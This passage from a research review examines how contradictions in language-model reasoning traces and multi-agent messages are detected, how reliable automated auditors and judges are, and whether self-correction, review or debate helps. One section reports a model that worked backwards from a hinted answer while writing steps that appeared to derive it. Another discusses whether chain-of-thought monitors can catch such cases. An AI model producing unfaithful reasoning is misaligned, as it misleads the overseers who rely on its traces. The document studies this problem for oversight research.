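Most of these errors were on abandoned paths and did not directly harm the answer. An auditor that flags every error equally would make the few that matter hard to find. The models rarely caught their own errors. Between 40 and 59 per cent received no later check, and the first later check caught only 5 to 31 per cent.

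ARBOR can check only tasks whose rules are understood well enough to program, and Li and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3 models solving puzzles and planning problems. They note that it does not yet cover open-ended reasoning, mathematical proof or the work of agents. Extracting claims was harder than labelling operations. The labelling model chose an acceptable operation for at least 89 per cent of steps, but the content it extracted exactly matched the reference for only 78 to 85 per cent. The team had also used the traces in this test to develop the labelling model.

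The methods differ in what they can find and in where their costs fall:

| Method | Suited to | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Conflicts that depend on wording or context | Misses many faulty steps, and gives no proof | About 3 to 40 cents per solution in *Reasoning Jury* |
| Pairwise classifier | Direct conflicts between two claims | Cannot find conflicts that need three or more | Up to three minutes per trace for Jaulmes and Alam |
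| Logic and solver | Conflicts of number, order or rule among any number of claims | Errors in translation | At least one model call per step, and often several |
| Dependency tree | Conflicts with much earlier assumptions | Needs a task with programmable rules | Model calls to label the steps, and new rules for each type of task |

### Helping people read traces

Every automatic method makes mistakes, so a person may have to check what it flags. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users how they inspect reasoning traces. The users found the traces long, repetitive and hard to follow when the model revised earlier statements. The team then built ReasonDiag, which displays a trace as a diagram. Lines connect each step to its premises, suspected errors are red, and users can click to see the evidence against a step.

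ReasonDiag looks for errors by searching the web for evidence on factual claims and using Z3 to test whether each step follows from its premises. On the 13 annotated traces, it found an average of 80 per cent of the faulty sentences, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66 per cent, and 43 per cent of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, because checking a flag is quicker than searching a whole trace. About 44 per cent of the false alarms resulted from ReasonDiag's own mistakes on earlier steps. In the museum trace, for example, wrongly rejecting the £6 ticket price in step 2 could lead it to flag steps 3, 4 and 8 as well.

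Sixteen people then used the tool on two traces. One participant, a mathematics student, started from the wrong answer to a 97-step subtraction problem and followed the red lines back to the error that caused it. The model had mentioned borrowing one from the thousands but had not reduced that digit in its calculation. On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 5.44 for showing how errors spread. One complained that with many crossing lines it was impossible to tell which steps were connected.

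The ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that it made them more accurate. Chen and colleagues did not report how many errors participants diagnosed correctly, and they had no comparison group that worked from the plain text. Some participants wanted the tool to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence. An auditor looking for contradictions needs the same distinction, because the tool marks both in red.

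### Auditing several agents

When several agents work together, the auditor has to record the text of each claim, which agent made it and when, what that agent had read, and who received the message.

Who makes a claim matters because a reported disagreement between agents is not a contradiction, as the scan example showed. An auditor can distinguish the two by checking each agent's claims as one group and the lead's conclusions as another. The method of He and colleagues accepts such groups, although they tested it on fact-checking claims and retrieved documents, not on conversations between agents.

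What each agent has read matters when it changes its mind between rounds, because a newly received quote can explain a change of price.

The auditor must also choose where to inspect the system. Suppose agent A reads the coach company's current quote of £310 and reports only that a coach is available. Agent B reads last year's invoice for £280 and reports that the trip will cost £496. The lead concludes that £500 is enough.

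| Inspection point | What the auditor sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents read | Quotes of £310 and £280 | Two prices that conflict if both are for this trip |
| What the lead received | A coach is available; the trip costs £496 | No conflict |
| The final report | £500 is enough | No conflict |

Only the record of what the agents read shows that the team had the evidence and lost it.

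Inspecting more points can also create false alarms, since agents may disagree early and settle the matter later. The auditor therefore has to follow each conflict through to the final report before calling it unresolved. Adding inspection points can also raise the published per-case rate, even if the agents' behavior doesn't change.

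## How far can the results of such checks be trusted?

Many published failure rates come from an automated auditor, so they are only as accurate as the auditor. Zhu and colleagues, who studied simulated medical teams, tested their auditor against human experts. Their audit framework, MedAgentAudit, uses the model Gemini-3-Flash to read the records of 14,400 cases at fixed steps and mark ten kinds of failure. It found neglect of contradictions in 5.48 per cent of the cases it checked for that failure.

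For each kind of failure, the team randomly chose 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not. Three clinical experts judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority view counted as the truth. For neglect of contradictions, the verdicts were:

| | Experts found a failure | Experts found none |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged the step | 17 | 3 |
| Auditor did not flag it | 1 | 19 |

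The auditor looks very good on four measures. Its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, is 0.944 (17 of 18). Its specificity, the share of sound steps it leaves unflagged, is 0.864 (19 of 22). Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 0.85 (17 of 20). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, is 0.895.

### When the experts disagree

The experts agreed less about neglect of contradictions than about any of the other nine failures. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.414 for neglect of contradictions and averaged 0.631 across all ten failures.

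This figure and the table above together imply that the experts split two to one on 16 or 17 of the 40 steps. If it was 17, two experts picked at random gave the same verdict on 71.7 per cent of steps, and chance alone would produce 51.7 per cent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

(0.717 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517) = 0.414

On about two fifths of the steps, a single changed expert vote would have reversed the majority verdict that the team used as the correct answer when scoring the auditor. The auditor still did no worse than the experts by this measure, since it matched the majority on 36 of 40 steps (90 per cent), while the experts' individual votes matched it about 86 per cent of the time. But a rate of neglected contradictions depends heavily on who decides what counts as one.

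Medical arguments can produce such disagreement. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the aggregator described the differences as matters of terminology. A reader has to know the rules to see that they conflict. The amount of context may also matter. Two experts who coded complete records for the same failure reached an agreement of 0.72 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa, whereas the three experts in the later test saw only the material needed to judge one step. The two tests also used different samples and statistics, so context may not explain the difference in agreement.

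### From 40 steps to 15,601

The sample also gives a misleading picture of how many failures the auditor misses. Missed failures can only be among the unflagged steps, which make up half of the sample but 95.3 per cent of the steps checked for this failure across the whole study. The auditor flagged only 735 of those 15,601 steps.

To estimate the true rate, each half of the sample has to count in proportion to the steps it represents. Experts confirmed 85 per cent of the flagged steps and found a failure in 5 per cent of the unflagged ones:

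0.047 × 0.85 + 0.953 × 0.05 = 0.040 + 0.048 = 0.088

| | In the sample of 40 | Estimate for all 15,601 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that the auditor flagged | 50% | 4.7% |
| Steps with a real failure | 45% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 46% |
| Specificity | 86% | 99% |

By this estimate, the auditor rarely flags a sound step but misses more than half of the failures, and the true failure rate per step is nearly twice the reported one. The per-case rate of 5.48 per cent is probably also too low, but the same calculation cannot correct it because the experts judged only individual steps.

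The estimate is very uncertain, because most of it rests on one missed failure among 20 steps. A standard 95 per cent interval for 1 in 20 runs from 0.1 to 24.9 per cent. The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about 4 per cent, with the auditor catching 97 per cent of failures, to about 28 per cent, with the auditor catching 14 per cent. Even this range leaves out the uncertainty in the 85 per cent figure, since 17 out of 20 is compatible with 62 to 97 per cent. If the majority had judged the one missed step differently, the estimated failure rate would have been 4.0 per cent, with no failures missed.

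Zhu and colleagues conclude from their results for all ten failures that the auditor rarely misses one, but their sample is too small to support this for neglect of contradictions. Experts would have to check many more unflagged steps. If they checked 400 and again found failures in 5 per cent of them, the estimated rate would lie between roughly 7 and 11 per cent.

The problem arises whenever researchers use the auditor's verdicts to choose a validation sample. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find pregnancies and fetal harm in police crash reports, notes that how a validation sample is drawn determines which error rates it can estimate. Its own sample also depended on the model's output, so the paper weights the results before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

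### Correcting a reported rate

If an auditor's sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate from the flagged rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

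With the medical auditor's published figures, the formula gives an impossible result:

(0.047 + 0.864 − 1) / (0.944 + 0.864 − 1) = −0.11

The formula gives an impossible failure rate of minus 11 per cent because of the published specificity of 0.864. An auditor with that specificity would wrongly flag 13.6 per cent of sound steps, but this one flagged only 4.7 per cent of all steps. The published specificity therefore describes the balanced sample and cannot hold for the whole study. With the estimates for all steps, the formula necessarily returns 8.8 per cent, because those estimates come from the same calculation.

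A useful correction also needs many human-labelled examples. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and gives a positive verdict 30 per cent of the time. Even with unlimited test data, the correction then needs about 200 human-labelled examples to narrow the 95 per cent interval to less than ten percentage points. An interval of that width would still be too wide for a failure that affects only a few per cent of steps.

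As a judge's sensitivity and specificity fall, the correction formula's denominator shrinks towards zero, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then widen sharply. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a judge monitoring commercial transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate, and only independent human checks can put a limit on it.

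A single correction also assumes that the auditor makes the same errors with every system. That is doubtful in the medical study, because Gemini-3-Flash audited its own work as well as that of other models. Its rate of neglected contradictions on text questions was 0.64 per cent of steps, compared with 2.2 to 12.2 per cent for the others. On image questions, however, GPT-5.2 had a slightly lower rate than Gemini-3-Flash (3.1 against 3.3 per cent). These results do not clearly show that the auditor favoured its own work, but 40 validated steps are too few to measure its errors for each model.

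### Judges that the reasoning persuades

A reasoning trace gives a judge model more to check, but it is also an argument for the answer. To separate these effects, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked ten judge models whether answers were correct, first without the reasoning behind them and then with it. The table covers 500 factual questions that Qwen3-8B had answered, 23.2 per cent of them correctly.

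| Judge | Answers passed without the trace | Answers passed with it | Verdicts correct without it | Verdicts correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama3-70B | 66.4% | 79.0% | 54.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

The weaker judges passed more answers when they saw the reasoning, and most of the additional answers they passed were wrong. The stronger judges could use the reasoning to find mistakes, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became too strict, rejecting 44 per cent of the correct answers, up from 9 per cent without the reasoning. All the judges, including the stronger ones, passed more answers when the reasoning came from a better model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looks plausible even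 when the answer is wrong.

In a further test, the team inserted four true but irrelevant statements into each trace, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When the statements came at the start, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6 to 18.4 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4 to 1.0 per cent. GPT-4o's rate fell less, to 39.2 per cent, when they came at the end. False statements usually lowered pass rates further, but adding more of them did not consistently increase the effect. The judges' verdicts therefore depended partly on how smoothly the text read.

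These judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and they were asked whether an answer was correct, not whether a trace contradicted itself. An auditor that could reason first and only had to look for contradictions might be harder to sway. Results from newer judges give some support for this. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on tasks with images and found that a plausible explanation reduced their rejection of wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers. Even among wrong answers that the judges had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36 to 39 per cent once a plausible explanation was added. An explanation that offered no support for the answer changed only 10 per cent of these verdicts.

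Judges also struggle to check a single step. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in reasoning traces and examined what the judge o4-mini wrote about them. The judge tended to write that a step "does not follow" or contradicts what came before when it caught the change, and that the step "directly follows" when it missed it. The changes it caught were more often in steps with fractions, roots and sums, while those it missed were more often in steps with procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". An auditor may therefore be better at finding a conflict between two arrival times than one between two lines of argument.

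### Errors in long traces

Conflicting claims in a long trace may be hundreds of sentences apart, so scores from short examples may not apply. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, one of the first tests of error detection in long traces. It uses traces from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, code and general reasoning. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measures the effect of length for agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of its records, judges' accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower at finding the first error and 4 to 13 points lower on individual steps. The test covers all kinds of error, and according to its analysis, judges overlooked small errors in long text.

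Some benchmarks use planted errors because natural ones are very unevenly distributed among types. *ReasoningLens* (2026) introduces LensBench, for which GPT-5.4 removed traces that already contained errors and inserted new errors into the rest. The answer key identifies the planted errors precisely, but it omits any natural errors that GPT-5.4 overlooked, so an auditor that finds one loses marks for a false alarm. GPT-5.4 also chose which errors to plant, so they may resemble those that models can already find.

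Missed errors also matter more in long traces. *Reasoning Jury* used a panel of four models to audit 1,920 solutions to competition mathematics problems, averaging 154 steps each. The panel flagged 8,711 of the 295,453 steps. If one per cent of the remaining steps were also faulty, the panel would have missed about 2,900 faulty steps, a third as many as it flagged.

### Does the trace reflect the computation?

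Even a perfect audit covers only what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. A trace can pass a consistency check even though a reader would reject the process behind it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes such a case, a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint that the answer is 4. The model's written steps led to 4, but an analysis of its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen the intermediate value 0.8 to fit.

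Conversely, some traces contain a contradiction that did not affect the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by altering one step of a correct trace, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. In the ferry example, this could mean changing the arrival time from 10:45 to 10:55. The model could follow the altered time and conclude that the traveller misses the ferry, or it could openly correct the error. It could also continue as if the time were still 10:45 and put her at the pier at 11:00, which would leave an unresolved contradiction in the trace but a correct answer.

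| Questions given to Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy without changes | Ignored the altered step | Corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model almost always reached the right answer on easy problems despite the altered step, but on hard problems the step often determined the answer. The kind of alteration explains little of this difference. Even when the team changed only numbers, the model followed the change 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in school mathematics. The 40.9 per cent figure may be too high, because human readers judged that in 40 per cent of one group of the hard-reasoning failures, the model had ignored the altered step and gone wrong for another reason.

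Jia and Mu argue that this makes traces hard to monitor, because traces are uninformative on easy tasks and errors spread on hard tasks before a monitor can intervene. The second reason is weaker than the first, because an auditor can still intervene if it reads the finished trace before anyone acts on the answer, and contradictions are most likely to matter on hard tasks.

The experiment also suggests that counts of unresolved contradictions can depend heavily on how the judge model is prompted. For cases where the tested model had not followed the error, a judge model classified whether it had ignored the altered step or corrected it, which is close to classifying whether a contradiction is unresolved. Across four differently worded prompts, the share of "ignored" verdicts ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. Two human readers agreed with each other on 97.4 per cent of a sample of 500, so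 the distinction was clear enough to people. Their verdicts most often matched those from the prompt that was strictest about what counts as a correction. Researchers who publish such a rate should therefore publish the prompt with it and check the rate against human judgments.

The altered steps were not the models' own mistakes, and the three models tested were small. But models' own errors can also leave the answer unaffected. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes traces in which a written error later disappears without comment, so following the steps literally would not lead to the model's answer.

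There is also good evidence that traces are informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Jia and Mu's results fit this, as do those of Yu and colleagues, who found that traces had more influence on answers where training greatly improved accuracy. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), models solved logic programs under a specified interpretation of "not", and an audit checked whether their reasoning supported their correct answers. It did for nearly all the correct answers from frontier models. For one of the harder interpretations, it did for only 1 of 23 correct answers from a Qwen model and none of 25 from a Llama model. The audit excluded traces that stated nothing checkable, and a supporting argument may not be the one the model used, but the results are still good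 evidence that the strongest models' written reasoning is informative.

Attempts to detect unfaithful traces automatically have had limited success. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several metrics with human labels on 633 traces. Three of the metrics were moderately informative when the answer was correct, but none was detectably better than chance when the answer was wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful.

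*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should treat unfaithfulness as a problem to work on, not as a reason to stop evaluating reasoning. It recommends changing a trace to see whether the answer changes. It also points out that a faithful trace can be wrong, so an auditor would still have to look for contradictions even if every trace were faithful. Like Salimi and colleagues, *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) takes the more modest approach of looking for contradictions between steps without assuming the trace is faithful.

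That approach is enough for some purposes, but not for an evaluator who wants to know why the model gave its answer. A traveller who reads two arrival times for one train has been misinformed, whatever happened inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two links, one from the model's computation to its trace and one from the trace to a monitor's verdict, and argues that evidence for one does not establish the other. In one of its case studies, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. The test set was small and balanced, so, as with the medical auditor, the result is weak evidence of how many changed answers the monitor would miss where they are rare.

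Faithfulness matters less for messages between agents, because an agent that aggregates them has only their text to work from, however the senders arrived at it. If one message gives a coach price of £280 and another gives £310, the aggregator has to draw its answer from conflicting information.

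## Does telling models to check for contradictions help?

The simplest remedy for neglected contradictions is to tell the model to check for them, without any outside tool. Models often find a conflict when asked whether particular claims contradict each other. When asked more generally to review an answer, they correct some wrong answers and abandon some right ones, so accuracy can rise or fall. Most of the studies below score only final answers, which is an indirect measure because a model can remove a contradiction by keeping the wrong claim, or reach the right answer with the contradiction still in its trace.

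### Two results from 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, without telling the models whether the first answer was right. The team measured only final accuracy.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
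| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options often sounded relevant. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushed GPT-3.5 towards another option.

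Earlier studies reported gains from self-correction, but some stopped the review as soon as the answer matched the answer key. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions. Another study described the task more fully in the review prompt than in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller description into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 per cent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

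Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, looked for contradictions directly and had more success. They had models write short encyclopedic descriptions, and then checked each sentence as follows:

1. A model receives the text before the sentence, with part of one fact left blank, and writes the sentence again.
2. A model explains whether the two versions contradict each other and gives a verdict.
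3. If they do, a model removes the conflicting information from the original sentence.

In one description, the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. A second version gave his birth year as 1960, so the revised sentence kept only his country of birth.

When ChatGPT checked its own descriptions, it found 83.2 per cent of the contradictions, and 84.2 per cent of its flags were correct. The revisions removed 89.5 per cent of the contradictions and lost almost no other information. But they removed contradictions without resolving them, so the reader still does not learn that Freeman was born in 1957. Deleting both dates was sensible here, and in 63.1 per cent of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs both sentences were false. Deletion would not help with the ferry trace, where the answer needs an arrival time. Detecting contradictions used 79 times as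 many tokens as writing the description, and removing them used 90 times as many.

The two results are compatible because the models had different tasks. Judging whether an answer is right requires some knowledge of the subject, but a model can often detect that 1955 and 1960 conflict even if it can't tell whether either date is correct.

### Errors in the model's own words

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise it, or because it does not look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually object. If the model's own reply begins with that claim, it may simply stop there. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as:

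1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error but 20 per cent after its own, its blind spot would be 75 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models without reasoning training. Reasoning models generally had little or none, although a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a blind spot of 49 per cent on the easiest questions.

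Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7 to 86.8 per cent correct, slightly above its score with thinking on. However, every question in the benchmark came with an error, so the results can't show whether "Wait" also leads models to abandon correct answers. Most of the errors were also not the models' own. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent.

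Reasoning models already write "wait" unprompted, usually to little effect. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85 to 95 per cent of Qwen3-8B's rechecks only confirmed earlier steps. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking after it had answered, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The two models' corrections improved when the team gave them more specific prompts on 62 cases they had failed to correct, asking them to explain the failure, consider alternatives and change strategy. However, as in Tsui's benchmark, every answer in this test was wrong to begin with.

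Measuring only final accuracy can also miss contradictions that remain in the reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into reasoning traces for school mathematics problems. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached the right answer with the error left uncorrected in the trace in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6 per cent.

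### When a second look lowers accuracy

Whether a recheck pays depends partly on how often the first answer is right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this with a formula, where A is the initial accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects and H is the share of right answers that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

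Llama-3.1-8B began with only 17.4 per cent of school mathematics problems right. Revision corrected 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1 per cent of its right ones:

0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191 = 0.289 − 0.033 = 0.256

That is a gain of almost 26 percentage points. A model with the same two rates that started at 90 per cent accuracy would lose about 14 points, because it would have few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. In practice, better models may spoil fewer answers.

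Across 29 models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. All five of Zhang's revision prompts lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, but the neutral prompt lowered it least, and the more forceful ones turned more correct answers into wrong ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports better results, with the most consistent gains on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. If that holds, a recheck should help with the ferry trace, where the model only has to redo an addition.

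Newer models also change right answers to wrong ones when asked to reconsider. In *SciΠvot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and three other models 248 decisions from real research projects. Each model chose between an AI agent's original plan and a version corrected by a senior researcher. After a first request to reconsider, the models changed 422 wrong choices to right and 302 right choices to wrong, and average accuracy rose from 39.2 to 44.0 per cent. After a second request, they changed 264 wrong choices to right and 305 right choices to wrong, and accuracy fell to 42.3 per cent.

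In one of these projects, a small model had scored zero on some coding tests, and the agent proposed testing a larger model. Claude Opus 5 first agreed. When it reviewed that decision, it questioned the scoring program, which was faulty. In a second review, it returned to testing the larger model, based on a premise that the project's code contradicted. The team selected cases where models' choices varied, so these rates do not describe ordinary research decisions.

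A prompt that asks a model to check for contradictions may also favour one of the claims. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events and gave them a passage containing a false answer. The baseline prompt let a model use its own knowledge. A "Verify" prompt asked it to check whether the passage was reliable, but also gave the passage priority. o4-mini adopted the false answer 87.0 per cent of the time under "Verify" and 33.9 per cent under the baseline. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3 to 62.5 per cent, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

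The priority rule probably did more damage than the check. On more recent events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check led to even more false answers than "Verify", by about 2 to 18 percentage points. The prompts also differed in other wording, so this comparison does not fully isolate the check's effect. Lai and Huang scored only final answers, so a model may have detected a conflict and followed the passage anyway.

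### False alarms

Models told to check for contradictions also flag some that are not there. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) measured how often models' flags in companies' privacy policies were correct. When the prompt did not define a contradiction, 17.1 per cent of a Gemini model's flags and 9.1 per cent of a GPT model's were correct. When it did, these figures rose to 25.0 and 26.3 per cent. The prompt without a definition produced a flag in WhatsApp's policy that may have resulted simply from different company names.

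Sadowski and Chudziak's tax study had far fewer false alarms. When the four accurate models verified the unaltered cases, they wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of them on average, and at most 5.5 per cent.

Even a low rate of false flags can be a problem if contradictions are rare. If 10 of 1,000 texts contain a contradiction, a check that finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of the other texts would produce 8 correct flags and about 25 false ones. If a model changed its answer after every flag, most of the changes would be unnecessary.

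### Review by another model

Tsui's results suggest that having one model check another's work might avoid the blind spot, because the error is no longer in the checker's own words. Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested this in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* with 48 pairs of models. One model answered, and the other read the answer and either kept or corrected it. The models in each pair took both roles, which gave 96 combinations. They measured final accuracy and did not count contradictions.

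Having one model review another's answers beat the stronger model working alone in only 9 of the 96 combinations, and in 23 it did worse than the model under review did alone. Review by Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics by 33.2 percentage points, but Qwen3-8B would have scored another 6.4 points higher by answering the questions itself.

The reviewers often gave up their own correct answers. For example, one question asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, because these numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own. When reviewing Llama's answer, it correctly wrote that the primes run up to 31, but it copied the list that stopped at 29 and approved the answer 10.

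When the reviewer could solve a problem that the first model had got wrong, the final answer was right only 40 per cent of the time with stronger reviewers and 17 per cent with weaker ones. The second pass alone does not explain this, because models that reviewed their own right answers kept over 90 per cent of them. Review also cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as using the stronger model alone. A simple program that chose between two independent answers cost less than review and was 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate. The models tested were open-weight and had up to 72 billion parameters, so more capable reviewers than these may do better.

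### Debate

In a debate, every agent reads the others' answers and may revise its own. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After two rounds, a majority vote decided each team's answer. The researchers compared this with a vote on the agents' first answers.

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 team and task combinations, although many differences were small. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Debate lowered accuracy most, from 40 to 28 per cent, in a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents answering general-knowledge questions. It raised accuracy most, from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent, on the same questions in a team with one agent of each kind. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 per cent on those questions.

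Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether gains from debate come from what the agents tell one another. They ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds under three conditions: the agents read one another's reasoning, read reasoning about unrelated problems, or revised their answers alone. A vote then decided each team's answer.

| Model | Questions | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
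|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science and logic | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Science and logic | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science and logic | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

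Debate did better than a single answer in four of the six rows, but never better than revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Llama, both differences between debate and revising alone could be due to chance. Ministral's agents abandoned correct answers in mathematics 70 per cent of the time. Debate also made agreement a poor guide to accuracy. On the science and logic questions, 90.1 per cent of Qwen's agents agreed after debate, compared with 81.7 per cent after revising alone, but fewer teams were right.

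Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the gains over a single answer to repeated revision. Voting may explain part of the gains, because only the team voted on its answer. Comparing the team's result with a vote on ten independent first answers would separate the effects of revision and voting. In 2023, Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Debate with nine responses raised accuracy from 76.7 to 83.0 per cent, but a vote on nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent.

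The strongest results for discussion come from the hidden-profile tests described earlier, in which better-organised discussion greatly improved accuracy. The agents in those tests start with different facts, so they can give each other evidence they lack. Wynn and colleagues, and separately Bertalanič and Fortuna, ran debates in which every agent received the same question and no private information.

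### Blocking the harmful revisions

Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that filtering revisions to accept the helpful ones and block the harmful ones is as hard as knowing whether the first answer was right. A revision does harm exactly when it replaces a right answer, so a filter that recognises harmful revisions must also recognise right first answers.

To see how well models can do this, Hu showed them how many peers disagreed with their answer and let them change it. The best signals, such as the model's confidence, separated right from wrong first answers with a score between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter that caught about 95 per cent of the harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier trained on the models' written reasons for revising did no better than chance.

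The argument is sound for questions with one right answer, but it doesn't rule out useful consistency checks. A contradiction can be evidence about the first answer. In the ferry trace, redoing the addition shows that 10:55 was a slip, so an answer that depends on it is no longer supported. Hu did not test this kind of signal. The peers' messages contained only counts of answers and sometimes confidence levels, so the models had little to base a revision on. Hu's "beneficial" revisions also include changes from one wrong answer to another.

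Hu recommends giving a model more information before it revises its answer, for example with retrieved evidence or an external verifier. Avoiding peers that all make the same mistake also helps. Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers were divided.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose that a researcher wants to test the instruction "list any conflicts before answering". The ferry problem could appear in three versions:

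| Timetables supplied | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Both list an arrival at 10:45 | Answer without a flag |
| One lists 10:45 and the other 10:55 for the same train | Report the conflict and what depends on it |
| One lists 10:45 on weekdays and the other 10:55 on Sundays, and the trip is on a Monday | Answer without a flag |

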